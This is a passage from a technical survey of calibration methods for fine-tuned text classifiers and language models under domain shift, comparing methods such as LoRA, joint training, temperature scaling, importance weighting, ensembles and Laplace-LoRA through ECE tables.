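| Joint training, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
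| Joint training, WikiText, distilled | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |
| The same with label smoothing | 1.48 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.62 |

The methods differ more clearly on TwitterPPDB than on MNLI, where all of them at least halve the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning. On TwitterPPDB, adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and decay leave errors of 8 to 10 points, no better than the 7.9 that Desai and Durrett reached by scaling an ordinary RoBERTa with a temperature fitted on in-domain data. Joint training with WikiText cuts the error from 10.1 points to 1.3.

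A method's success on one pair of datasets does not predict its success on another. Decay towards the pretrained weights has the lowest calibration error on MNLI, 0.87 points, but its error on HellaSWAG is 8.21. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. He and colleagues chose a strength of 10 for SNLI and 20 for QQP but only 1 for SWAG, so the penalty did little to keep the SWAG model close to its pretrained weights.

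LoRA halves the error on HellaSWAG, to 4.4 points, but raises it on SWAG from 1.4 to 5.1. Label smoothing produces the same pattern. LoRA's accuracy on SWAG is also 4 points lower, so its gain on HellaSWAG may come from a looser fit rather than preserved features. He and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

Several of these methods lower accuracy. LoRA reduces it by 2.0 points on SNLI and 2.7 on QQP, and prefix tuning reduces it by 2.8 and 3.6. Mixout's accuracy on TwitterPPDB falls from 86.2% to 83.7%, close to the 81% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer on Li and colleagues' version of the test set. Joint training never reduces accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and with WikiText it raises accuracy on HellaSWAG by almost 2 points.

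The joint training's result on tweets seems to depend on both distillation and WikiText. Without distillation, the error on TwitterPPDB rises from 1.3 points to 2.9. When the masked text comes from the task itself, distillation makes little difference on TwitterPPDB and raises the error on HellaSWAG from 7.6 points to 10.1. WikiText may help because it is more varied than the task's text. The WikiText version was also less confident than the task-text version on passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books that neither version used in fine-tuning.

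Unlike an ensemble, these methods don't slow the classifier down, apart from a small overhead for adapters and prefixes. The three methods that freeze the encoder take 0.6 to 1 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, and decay takes about as long. On natural language inference and paraphrase detection, joint training takes twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and Mixout takes 2.4 times as long.

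### Tuned settings and copied baselines

Joint training had a tuning advantage over some of the other methods. He and colleagues report that they searched its settings on both the in-domain and the out-of-domain validation sets. They list values for the weight of the masked-word loss, the share of hidden words and the penalty on vector length that give 288 combinations, not counting batch sizes and text lengths. For adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, they compared six learning rates and kept the one with the best in-domain accuracy, which does not measure calibration.

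The search produced very different settings from task to task. In the WikiText version, the masked-word loss has a weight of 0.3 for SNLI and 4 for QQP. The QQP model also trained without the learning-rate schedule that the baseline used. Joint training got its 1.3 points on TwitterPPDB with labelled tweets guiding the choice of settings, so a developer who chose settings on Quora questions alone might not get the same result.

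Someone with as many labelled pairs of tweets as that validation set (5,060) could also use them to fit a temperature. Li and colleagues seem, from their numbers, to have done this, reaching 1.7 points on TwitterPPDB and 1.4 on HellaSWAG. Joint training reached 1.3 on TwitterPPDB and, with label smoothing, 1.6 on HellaSWAG. A fair test would give every method the same labels, or give none of them any labels.

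Park and Caragea also tuned the strength of label smoothing for each task, from 0.003 for RoBERTa on SNLI to 0.3 on SWAG. The plain guided version has no such setting and its errors are nearly as low, so this tuning explains little of the gain. Kong and colleagues used the same settings for all six datasets but tuned the competing methods on each one, which makes their in-domain comparison unusually favourable to those methods.

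Park and Caragea took their baseline results for ordinary fine-tuning from Desai and Durrett, as did Li and colleagues, which adds another uncertainty. Park and Caragea report standard deviations for these results, and RoBERTa's is 3.2 points on both MNLI and HellaSWAG, far more than the 0.2 and 0.65 in He and colleagues' rerun. With a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Chance could therefore account for much of guided Mixup's 2.2-point gain on MNLI, but not for its 9.5-point gain on HellaSWAG. Random seeds may also explain more of the gap between the two laboratories' HellaSWAG baselines than the rerun's small spread implies.

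Li and colleagues say that their method has a lower ECE than strong alternatives, including guided Mixup. For RoBERTa on new domains, this is true only after temperature scaling, and by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Before scaling, guided Mixup has the lower error on all three pairs, by 5 points on TwitterPPDB and almost 7 on HellaSWAG.

### Later work on encoders

Recent methods mostly build on LoRA and estimate the uncertainty in its small matrices. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes several, including Laplace-LoRA, which trains LoRA normally and then uses the curvature of the loss to estimate a range of plausible weights around the result. Much of this work concerns larger models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports lower calibration error on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

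*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) includes a test in the reverse direction, with RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI and evaluated on SNLI as the new domain. Its own method, SBA, is a Bayesian version of low-rank fine-tuning.

| Method | ECE on SNLI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 10.2 | 0.698 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.6 | 0.755 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA models | 6.2 | 0.789 |
| SBA | 5.3 | 0.808 |

This comparison is more informative than the earlier ones because it includes a ranking score. The better-calibrated methods also separate right answers from wrong ones better, so they do more than lower every confidence by the same amount. SBA's ECE is only 0.9 points lower than the ensemble's, and each has a standard deviation of 0.4.

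LoRA's error of 10.2 points is far above the 1.7 that He and colleagues measured on MNLI. The two figures don't conflict, because the direction, model size and training settings differ, but freezing most of the pretrained weights evidently does not guarantee good calibration on a new domain. The RoBERTa-large results include no ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, so it is unclear whether LoRA helped or harmed calibration there.

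## Recalibration with data from beyond the training domain

A temperature fitted on the training domain left most of the calibration error on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG uncorrected. Developers can often also get a few labelled examples from the new domain, unlabelled text from it, labelled data from several other domains, or material unrelated to the task. Labels from the new domain are the most dependable, although fitting to a very small sample can worsen the calibration of a classifier that was already nearly calibrated. The other data help only under assumptions that a developer cannot check without labels from the new domain.

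### When a correction carries over

Suppose a correction replaces each confidence $c$ with the accuracy observed at that confidence in the training domain. It will be right in the new domain only if

$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{right} \mid \hat p = c) = P_{\text{new}}(\text{right} \mid \hat p = c)$$

for every confidence $c$ that occurs there. The domains may still differ in how often each confidence occurs. If the new text produces more answers at 0.6 and fewer at 0.9, accuracy falls but the correction stays valid.

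A classifier's accuracy at a given confidence can change between domains even under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same and a given sentence pair would get the same label in either dataset. This can happen because a single confidence value covers many kinds of text, and their proportions can change. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to both literal and figurative sentence pairs, and is right on 90% of the literal ones and 60% of the figurative ones. If two thirds of these pairs are literal in the training domain, its accuracy at 0.8 is 80%, which is perfect calibration. If only one third are literal in the new domain, its accuracy at 0.8 falls to 70%, although no label has changed. To avoid this problem, a classifier's confidence would have to match its accuracy on each kind of text separately.

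Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show a larger failure in a simulation with two classes. The two domains differed only in their distribution of inputs, so a given input had the same probability of being positive in both. They corrected the probabilities from a small neural network with isotonic regression fitted on the old domain. Among inputs with a corrected probability of 0.7 to 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive in the old domain, but nearly 100% in the new one. On the new domain, the correction could move probabilities further from the truth.

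Converting a text to upper case also does not change its correct label. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, used this change to test Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large that chooses among listed options. They fitted histogram binning on ordinary text, applied it to the same items in upper case, and compared the results with those from a map fitted on the upper-case text. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over groups of questions with similar numbers of options. Maya-v1 is a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned further.

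| Model | Ordinary text, uncorrected | Upper case, uncorrected | Upper case, map from ordinary text | Upper case, map from upper-case text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 17.0 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| Maya-v1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 9.1 |

The map fitted on ordinary text reduced Laya's error by 9.1 points and the refitted map reduced it by 14.4, so 63% of the possible gain carried over, compared with only 38% for Maya-v1. This is probably because Laya was already badly calibrated on ordinary text, so its map contained a large correction that upper-case text also needed. Maya-v1 needed little correction on ordinary text, and most of its error on upper-case text was new. ALBERT's temperature from SNLI did little on MNLI for the same reason. The test is small, and a language model wrote and labelled all the items.

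### Labelled examples from the new domain

A developer who has labels from the new domain can refit the temperature on them. The number of labels needed depends partly on how precisely accuracy must be estimated. An estimate of accuracy $A$ from $n$ labeled examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 10 percentage points with 16 labels, 4 points with 100, 2 points with 400 and 1 point with 1,600.

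An error in the estimated accuracy leads to a similar error in the corrected confidence. Suppose a two-label classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time. The correct temperature is 2.1. If a sample of 100 shows an accuracy of 76% or 84%, the fitted temperature is 2.6 or 1.8, and confidence is 4 points too low or too high, which is still far better than the original 15 points. But RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI was only 1.5 points after in-domain scaling, and refitting its temperature on 100 labels could easily have made it worse.

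Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that fitting a temperature on 20 labelled examples can worsen the calibration of two large language models, PaLM2-Large and LLaMA-65B. On XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, PaLM2-Large's ECE rose from 5.9 points to 9.4. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, ECE rose by 1.6 points for PaLM2-Large and 1.1 for LLaMA-65B. With 20 labels and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 9 points, which is more than PaLM2-Large's original ECE on either dataset and slightly below LLaMA-65B's 10.9. They also chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on those 20 examples, and ECE is very noisy in so small a sample.

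Small samples worked better for Khan and Misri, who started from a larger error and fitted by minimizing log loss. They fitted a separate temperature for each group of questions. With 10 labels per group, the average ECE fell from 14.3 points to 8.9, and with 320 it fell to 7.8. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling once there were about 40 labels per group, and it reached 4.6 points with 320. Histogram binning needed about 40 labels per group to remove a substantial part of the error, and isotonic regression needed about 80.

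How the questions were grouped mattered more than the number of labels. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 7.3 points to 17.3. Labels from the new domain therefore may not improve calibration if the same correction is applied to answers that need opposite changes.

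### Unlabelled text and importance weighting

Unlabelled text is usually much easier to collect than labelled text, but it cannot guarantee calibration by itself. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a new domain in which the classifier gives every answer the same score. The answers might be right a quarter or three quarters of the time, and the unlabelled data would look identical in both cases. Any corrected confidence is therefore off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Methods that use unlabelled text have to assume something about the labels, and most assume covariate shift.

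Under that assumption, a developer can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new text. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a text $x$ in the old domain and $q(x)$ its probability in the new one, the importance weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For any loss $\ell$ computed on individual examples,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)] = E_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)],$$

because multiplying by $w(x)$ replaces $p(x)$ with $q(x)$ in the average, and the labels depend on $x$ in the same way in both domains. In the example with literal and figurative pairs, the literal pairs fall from two thirds to one third, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The figurative pairs rise from one third to two thirds and get a weight of 2. The weighted accuracy in the old domain is then 70%, exactly the accuracy in the new one. Fitting a temperature works the same way, with each old example's loss multiplied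 by its weight.

Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for real text, so researchers estimate the weights with a second classifier that learns to tell the two domains apart. If it has seen equal amounts of both and gives a text a probability $d(x)$ of coming from the new domain, then

$$w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

A text with $d = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1, and one with $d = 0.75$ gets a weight of 3. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) applies such weights to the squared error of the probabilities. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) uses a weighted form of ECE instead, because squared error also reflects accuracy.

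The method breaks down when the domains barely overlap. As $d$ approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, so a few old examples can dominate the fit. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, measures how concentrated the weights are. If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 12. Text that never occurs in the old domain is a worse problem, because there are no examples to weight.

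Errors in the weights grow too. Wang and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds $M$, the mean squared error of the estimated weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the domain classifier's probabilities. If the largest weight is 9, the factor is 10,000. The usual error may be much smaller than this limit, but the limit shows why researchers try to keep the weights low.

One way to do this is to learn features in which the two domains look alike and compute the weights from those features. Park and colleagues tested both steps on digit images from MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives ECE on the new dataset, averaged over ten runs.

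| Old → new data | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |

Between the two handwritten datasets, weighting alone cut the error from 36.9 points to 7.7 in one direction but raised it in the other. From MNIST to SVHN, it more than doubled the error, and the result varied by 9 points between runs. Most handwritten digits had weights close to zero for that shift, so the fit depended on a few examples. Aligning the features helped in three of the four cases.

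Aligning features does not by itself produce calibration. Wang and colleagues found that adaptation methods which raised accuracy on new image domains also raised ECE. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have risen more than their accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who knew the classifier's accuracy on the new text could choose a temperature that lowers mean confidence to match it, which would at least remove the signed gap between the two. Several methods try to estimate that accuracy from the confidences alone. The simplest uses the mean confidence after in-domain recalibration. This estimate is correct if the classifier is still calibrated on the new text, but the change of domain puts that in doubt.

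Average thresholded confidence, a method from 2022, does not need calibrated probabilities. The developer uses labelled data from the old domain to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. The share of answers above the same threshold on the new text is then the estimate:

$$\text{share}_{\text{old}}(\hat p > t) = A_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{new}} = \text{share}_{\text{new}}(\hat p > t).$$

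If a classifier labels 80% of texts from its training domain correctly, and 80% of its confidences on those texts exceed 0.75, the threshold is 0.75. If only 65% of its confidences on texts from the new domain exceed 0.75, its estimated accuracy there is 65%.

Estimating accuracy from confidence works when confidence falls as errors increase, in the proportion seen in the old domain. That relation may not carry over to the new domain, for example if the classifier relies on a shortcut. In Chen and colleagues' tests, T5's accuracy was 31 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, but its mean confidence was less than 3 points lower. Mean confidence would have overestimated accuracy on HANS by 37 points. Because confidence hardly changed, a threshold on it would probably miss most of the loss too. Setting a temperature from such an overestimate would leave the classifier overconfident.

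### Several labelled domains

A developer with data from only one domain cannot tell which parts of a correction are specific to that domain. With labelled data from several domains, the developer can fit one temperature on all of them together, or check how much the best temperature varies between them. Developers can also train the classifier to be calibrated on each domain separately. This discourages it from relying on shortcuts such as the word "oil" in the earlier news example, because no single confidence based on that word is right at both outlets.

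Roschewitz and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that learns to predict the temperature from the domain. They consider it impractical because calibration requires several domains that cover the kinds of shift that will occur later.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu train a similar predictor for language models. Their recalibrator, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, takes 20 unlabelled examples from the new source and predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those above each of ten confidence thresholds. They train it on 20,000 random mixtures of labelled domains, for which they can compute the true curve, and penalise overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

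The curve also gives the accuracy in each confidence bin. For example, if 85% of the 100 answers with confidence above 0.8 are right, and 95% of the 60 answers with confidence above 0.9 are right, then 85 − 57 = 28 of the 40 answers in between are right. Their corrected confidence is 28/40 = 0.70. The table compares ECE for this method and two kinds of temperature scaling.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | One temperature from all domains | Temperature from 20 labels | Recalibrator, 20 unlabelled examples |
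|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 5.9 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 7.4 |

The recalibrator has the lowest error in each row, although it uses no labels from the source it is correcting. It can do this because it has learned from other labelled data how well the language model performs on domains such as algebra or virology. The test mixtures were new, but their domains also appeared in training.

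In a harder test, they left ten of XNLI's 150 domains out of training. Each domain is one genre in one of 15 languages, so every genre still appeared in training in some language. They used the predicted curves to choose thresholds above which 90% of answers should be right. The thresholds met that target in 74% of new mixtures, against 63% for a single curve from all training domains and 43% for a curve from 20 labelled examples. They did not report ECE for this test. A genre unlike any in training could be much harder.

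Khan and Misri also fitted Laya's temperatures on six sets of questions and tested them on a seventh, leaving out each set in turn. Average ECE fell from 14.3 points to 9.9, compared with 7.3 when all seven sets were used in the fit. ECE rose on two of the sets, including a multilingual one, where it went from 5.8 points to 9.2. Across 33 versions of the model, refitting helped 31 when every set was used, but only 21 when the test set was left out.

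### Outliers in the calibration data

Outliers are easy to obtain because they need not resemble the new domain. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the data they used to recalibrate image classifiers, including classifiers of mammograms and satellite images. The best number of photographs varied, but about 10% as many as there were images in the ordinary calibration set worked well on most of their datasets.

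For single models, recalibrating with outliers gave the best calibration under shift of all the methods Roschewitz and colleagues compared. Ordinary temperature scaling with outliers did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. The distance between the outlier textures and the task's own images made no clear difference. But the outliers sometimes made calibration on familiar images considerably worse, and they often worsened the calibration of ensembles even on shifted images. For ensembles, the researchers recommend scaling each member without outliers before averaging.

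A plausible explanation is that classifiers are too confident about outliers, so including some raises the fitted temperature. That helps if the new domain also needs a higher temperature, as it did in all six of Desai and Durrett's text experiments. However, the increase needed ranged from 8% for RoBERTa on MNLI to more than threefold for BERT on HellaSWAG, and unrelated text does not indicate how large an increase the new domain needs. The image results make the method worth trying on text, but they do not show how many outliers a text classifier would need.

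### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab compared several of these options in one experiment. Their main comparison used eight of their language-model graders, or judges, which had 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. It covered eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. For each judge, they fitted a correction on one task and tested it on each of the other seven, which gave 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 cases. The table gives averages over these cases, and its last column shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse.

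| Data for the correction | Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Cases made worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 39.3 | – |
| One other task | Temperature | −0.147 | 28.1 | 13 |
| One other task | Platt scaling | −0.052 | 37.1 | 34 |
| One other task and unlabelled new text | Weighted Platt scaling | −0.052 | 37.1 | 34 |
| Seven other tasks | Temperature | −0.163 | 27.1 | 17 |
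| 16 labels from the new task | Temperature | −0.171 | 25.4 | 9 |
| 16 labels from the new task | Platt scaling | −0.136 | 25.7 | 12 |

Sixteen labels from the new task gave the best results, but a temperature fitted on another task gave most of the improvement. The judges were evidently overconfident on most tasks, so much of the correction was common to all of them. The uncertainty intervals for the three temperature methods overlap heavily, so their ranking could change in another sample. The source of the data mattered more for Platt scaling, probably because that method also fits an offset.

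These results are consistent with the finding that recalibrating with 20 labels harmed PaLM2-Large. The judges started with an ECE of 39 points, so even a rough correction helped, whereas PaLM2-Large started at about 6. The remaining errors of 25 points overstate the judges' miscalibration, because each test used only 24 items in four bins, and even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of roughly 15 points with so few items.

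Importance weighting made no difference on the real tasks, so Afrin and Shihab checked their implementation on an artificial shift with plenty of overlap. There, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as well as the true weights did. On the real tasks, the domain classifier could usually separate the old and new questions perfectly by their words. After the researchers capped the largest weights, all the old questions had about the same weight, so weighted and ordinary Platt scaling were almost identical. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be a good sign, but a high value can mean either that the domains are similar or that the weights contain no information. Features other than word counts might have shown more overlap.

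A correction from another task was less useful for judges that started with better probabilities. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases and by 0.018 on average. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the audit, showed the same pattern. Its score worsened by 0.052 with the correction from another task and improved by 0.052 with the one fitted on the new task.

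The difference in accuracy between two tasks poorly predicted whether Platt scaling would transfer from one to the other. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 new labels better predicted its error after correction. The judges output their confidence in words, so the gains may differ in size for softmax probabilities.

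## Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters

Language models with 7 billion or more parameters normally write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but developers can fine-tune them as classifiers. After fine-tuning on a few thousand multiple-choice questions, such a model often has a mean confidence above 95%, even when a third of its answers are wrong. Several methods published since 2023 can halve the expected calibration error (ECE) on similar question sets, but ECE usually stays above 10 points on unfamiliar subjects such as law.

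### Confidence from answer tokens

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, turned Llama2-7B into a classifier with a prompt that contains a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The developer keeps only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them to sum to 1. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, write this as

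$$p_{\mathcal T}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal T} p(y' \mid x)},$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of answer tokens. Suppose A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and other tokens share the remaining 0.25. The rescaled probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so the model answers A with a confidence of 0.60. Applying the softmax to the four letters' logits alone gives the same result, so ECE and temperature scaling work just as they do for an encoder.

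The rescaling may change little in practice. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B puts almost no probability outside the answer letters, even before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the correct letter. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which left about 6 million parameters to train, and trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each. The model therefore saw each of the 1,119 training questions in ARC-Challenge about 18 times and each of the 4,957 in OpenBookQA about four times. Both are sets of science questions, and ARC-Easy is a companion set to ARC-Challenge. BoolQ contains true-or-false questions, each about a passage.

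| Training and test dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | Log loss | Log loss of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 31.0 | 97.3 | 3.28 | 1.39 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 13.4 | 98.1 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 16.1 | 94.8 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 4.0 | 90.1 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

If the model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to 95% to 98% on the three science sets. On ARC-Challenge, it answers two thirds of the questions correctly, but its log loss is more than twice what it would be if it gave each option a probability of 25%. *BLoB* (2024) found the same pattern and attributes the low error on BoolQ to BoolQ's larger training set.

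### Testing on other question sets

To test the effect of a domain change, researchers usually fine-tune on one question set and measure accuracy, ECE and log loss on others. They often fine-tune on OpenBookQA, which includes a question about how mountains look to someone standing miles away from Mount Rushmore. ARC-Challenge has questions in a similar style, such as which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed. For a larger shift, researchers use MMLU subjects such as law or college physics.

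Moving from OpenBookQA to law questions is a different kind of shift from those in the encoder experiments on inference and paraphrase. The format stays the same, but the law questions require different knowledge and are much harder for the model. In the move from SNLI to MNLI, the language changes but the three labels and the kind of judgement do not.

Xie and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B can be used to roughly separate the effect of harder test questions from the effect of a change in training data. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, the model has an ECE of 6.5 points on ARC-Easy and 18.3 on ARC-Challenge. After fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE on ARC-Challenge is still 17.2, so the change in training data accounts for only about 1 of the 12 added points. Llama2-7B is better calibrated on ARC-Challenge after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA (22.2 points) than after fine-tuning on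 ARC-Challenge (31.0), and its accuracy is slightly higher. This is probably because ARC-Challenge's training set is small and the model is trained on it so many times.

All these question sets had appeared by 2021, before Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained, so the models' pretraining data may include some test questions with their answers. Memorised answers would raise accuracy and make the models look less overconfident. Llama2-7B's accuracy of 37% on law suggests that it had not memorised many of those questions. The Llama 3 model's 92% on SciQ, another science set, is harder to interpret because memorisation could have contributed to it.

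### Ensembles of LoRA models

LoRA makes ensembles of large models practical to store. LLaMA-13b takes up 25 GB and each set of LoRA weights only 30 MB, so Wang and colleagues could build an ensemble of five fine-tuned versions from one copy of the base model. In tests on six question sets, averaging the five versions' probabilities usually improved both accuracy and ECE. Averaging five dropout passes helped only slightly.

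They also fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU, and fine-tuned on some MMLU subjects and tested on others. The ensembles had lower ECE and log loss than single models on the new questions, although the results appear only as plots. Ensembling did not prevent the models fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA from forgetting what they needed for MMLU.

Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a shared pretrained checkpoint makes ensemble members too similar. They varied either the random starting weights of the LoRA matrices or the order of the training data. Either source produced a useful ensemble, and data order contributed more. A strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions could remove the benefit of ensembling, because it made the members predict alike.

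Yang and colleagues provide figures for Llama2-7B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The table gives ECE after 5,000 steps.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16.1 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Dropout averaging | 15.0 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 13.3 | 18.5 | 13.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 32.7 | 31.0 |
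| Last three checkpoints | 12.4 | 17.7 | 12.1 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 |

The ensemble removes only 7% to 17% of the error on the new sets. Averaging three checkpoints from a single training run does slightly better on five of the six sets, without extra training. This may be because the earlier checkpoints are less overconfident.

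*BLoB* reports a much lower error, 7.6 points on ARC-Challenge, for an ensemble of three LoRA models trained on OpenBookQA. It averages logits instead of probabilities, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because averaging logits can produce higher confidence. For example, if two models give one of two options a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.01, averaging probabilities gives 0.66, while averaging logits gives 0.82. The OpenBookQA results of the ensemble and another baseline are also swapped between the paper's two main tables, so its ensemble figures need some caution.

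### Laplace-LoRA

Laplace-LoRA treats the plausible weights as a bell-shaped distribution around the weights $\hat\theta$ that ordinary LoRA training produces:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\hat\theta,\ (F + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

The matrix $F$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how close to zero the weights should stay in the absence of data. The more precisely the training data determine a weight, the narrower its range of plausible values. For each question, the software computes how much this uncertainty would change the logits, samples logits from that range, and averages the resulting probabilities.

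An approximation for two options shows the effect. If the difference between their logits has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $s^2$, the confidence is roughly

$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\bigl(-d/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\bigr)}.$$

The square root acts as a temperature that varies between questions. With $d = 4.6$, confidence is 0.99 if the variance is zero and 0.89 if it is 10. The approximation can therefore lower confidence more on an unfamiliar question than on a familiar one with the same logits. Yang and colleagues found that random draws were more accurate than this approximation. The whole method used 1% to 5% more memory than LoRA training.

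Laplace-LoRA removes about 60% of the error on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets. Its benefit is less consistent on the MMLU subjects, where it removes 54% of the error in computer science but only 30% in law.

### Early stopping and temperature scaling

LoRA can do better than it did in the 5,000-step results. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on it. They also used the held-out questions to fit a temperature and choose $\lambda$.

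| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Last three checkpoints | 4.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 5.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
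| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |

Choosing the checkpoint this way lowers LoRA's uncorrected ECE by 7 to 18 points on the new sets, and accuracy stays about the same or improves slightly. Much of the calibration error that Laplace-LoRA corrected in the 5,000-step experiment therefore came from training for too long.

Temperature scaling removes 20% to 27% of the remaining error on every set, including OpenBookQA. It can probably remove more. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on each of five other datasets, scaling removed 47% to 82% of the error. The test of domain shift used only OpenBookQA for training, and scaling worked least well on that dataset. The scaled results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 6 points on the MMLU subjects.

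Even the corrected probabilities are of little use on law, where every method has a log loss between 1.49 and 1.81. Giving each option 25% would score better, at 1.39. In engineering, Laplace-LoRA's log loss of 1.27 is only slightly better than this baseline.

### Learning a range of weights during training

Variational methods learn the range of plausible weights during fine-tuning instead of estimating it afterwards. *BLoB* does this for one of LoRA's two matrices, $A$, by learning a mean and a variance for every entry. At each training step, the software draws a random $A$ from the current distribution $q$ and lowers

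$$-\,E_{A \sim q}\bigl[\log p(\text{answers} \mid A, B)\bigr] + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr).$$

The expectation rewards weights that still predict the training answers after random changes. The second term keeps $q$ close to a broad starting distribution $p$, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero. At test time, the software averages the predictions from ten random draws.

The table gives ECE for Llama2-7B trained on OpenBookQA. The LoRA and Laplace-LoRA results are *BLoB*'s own reruns.

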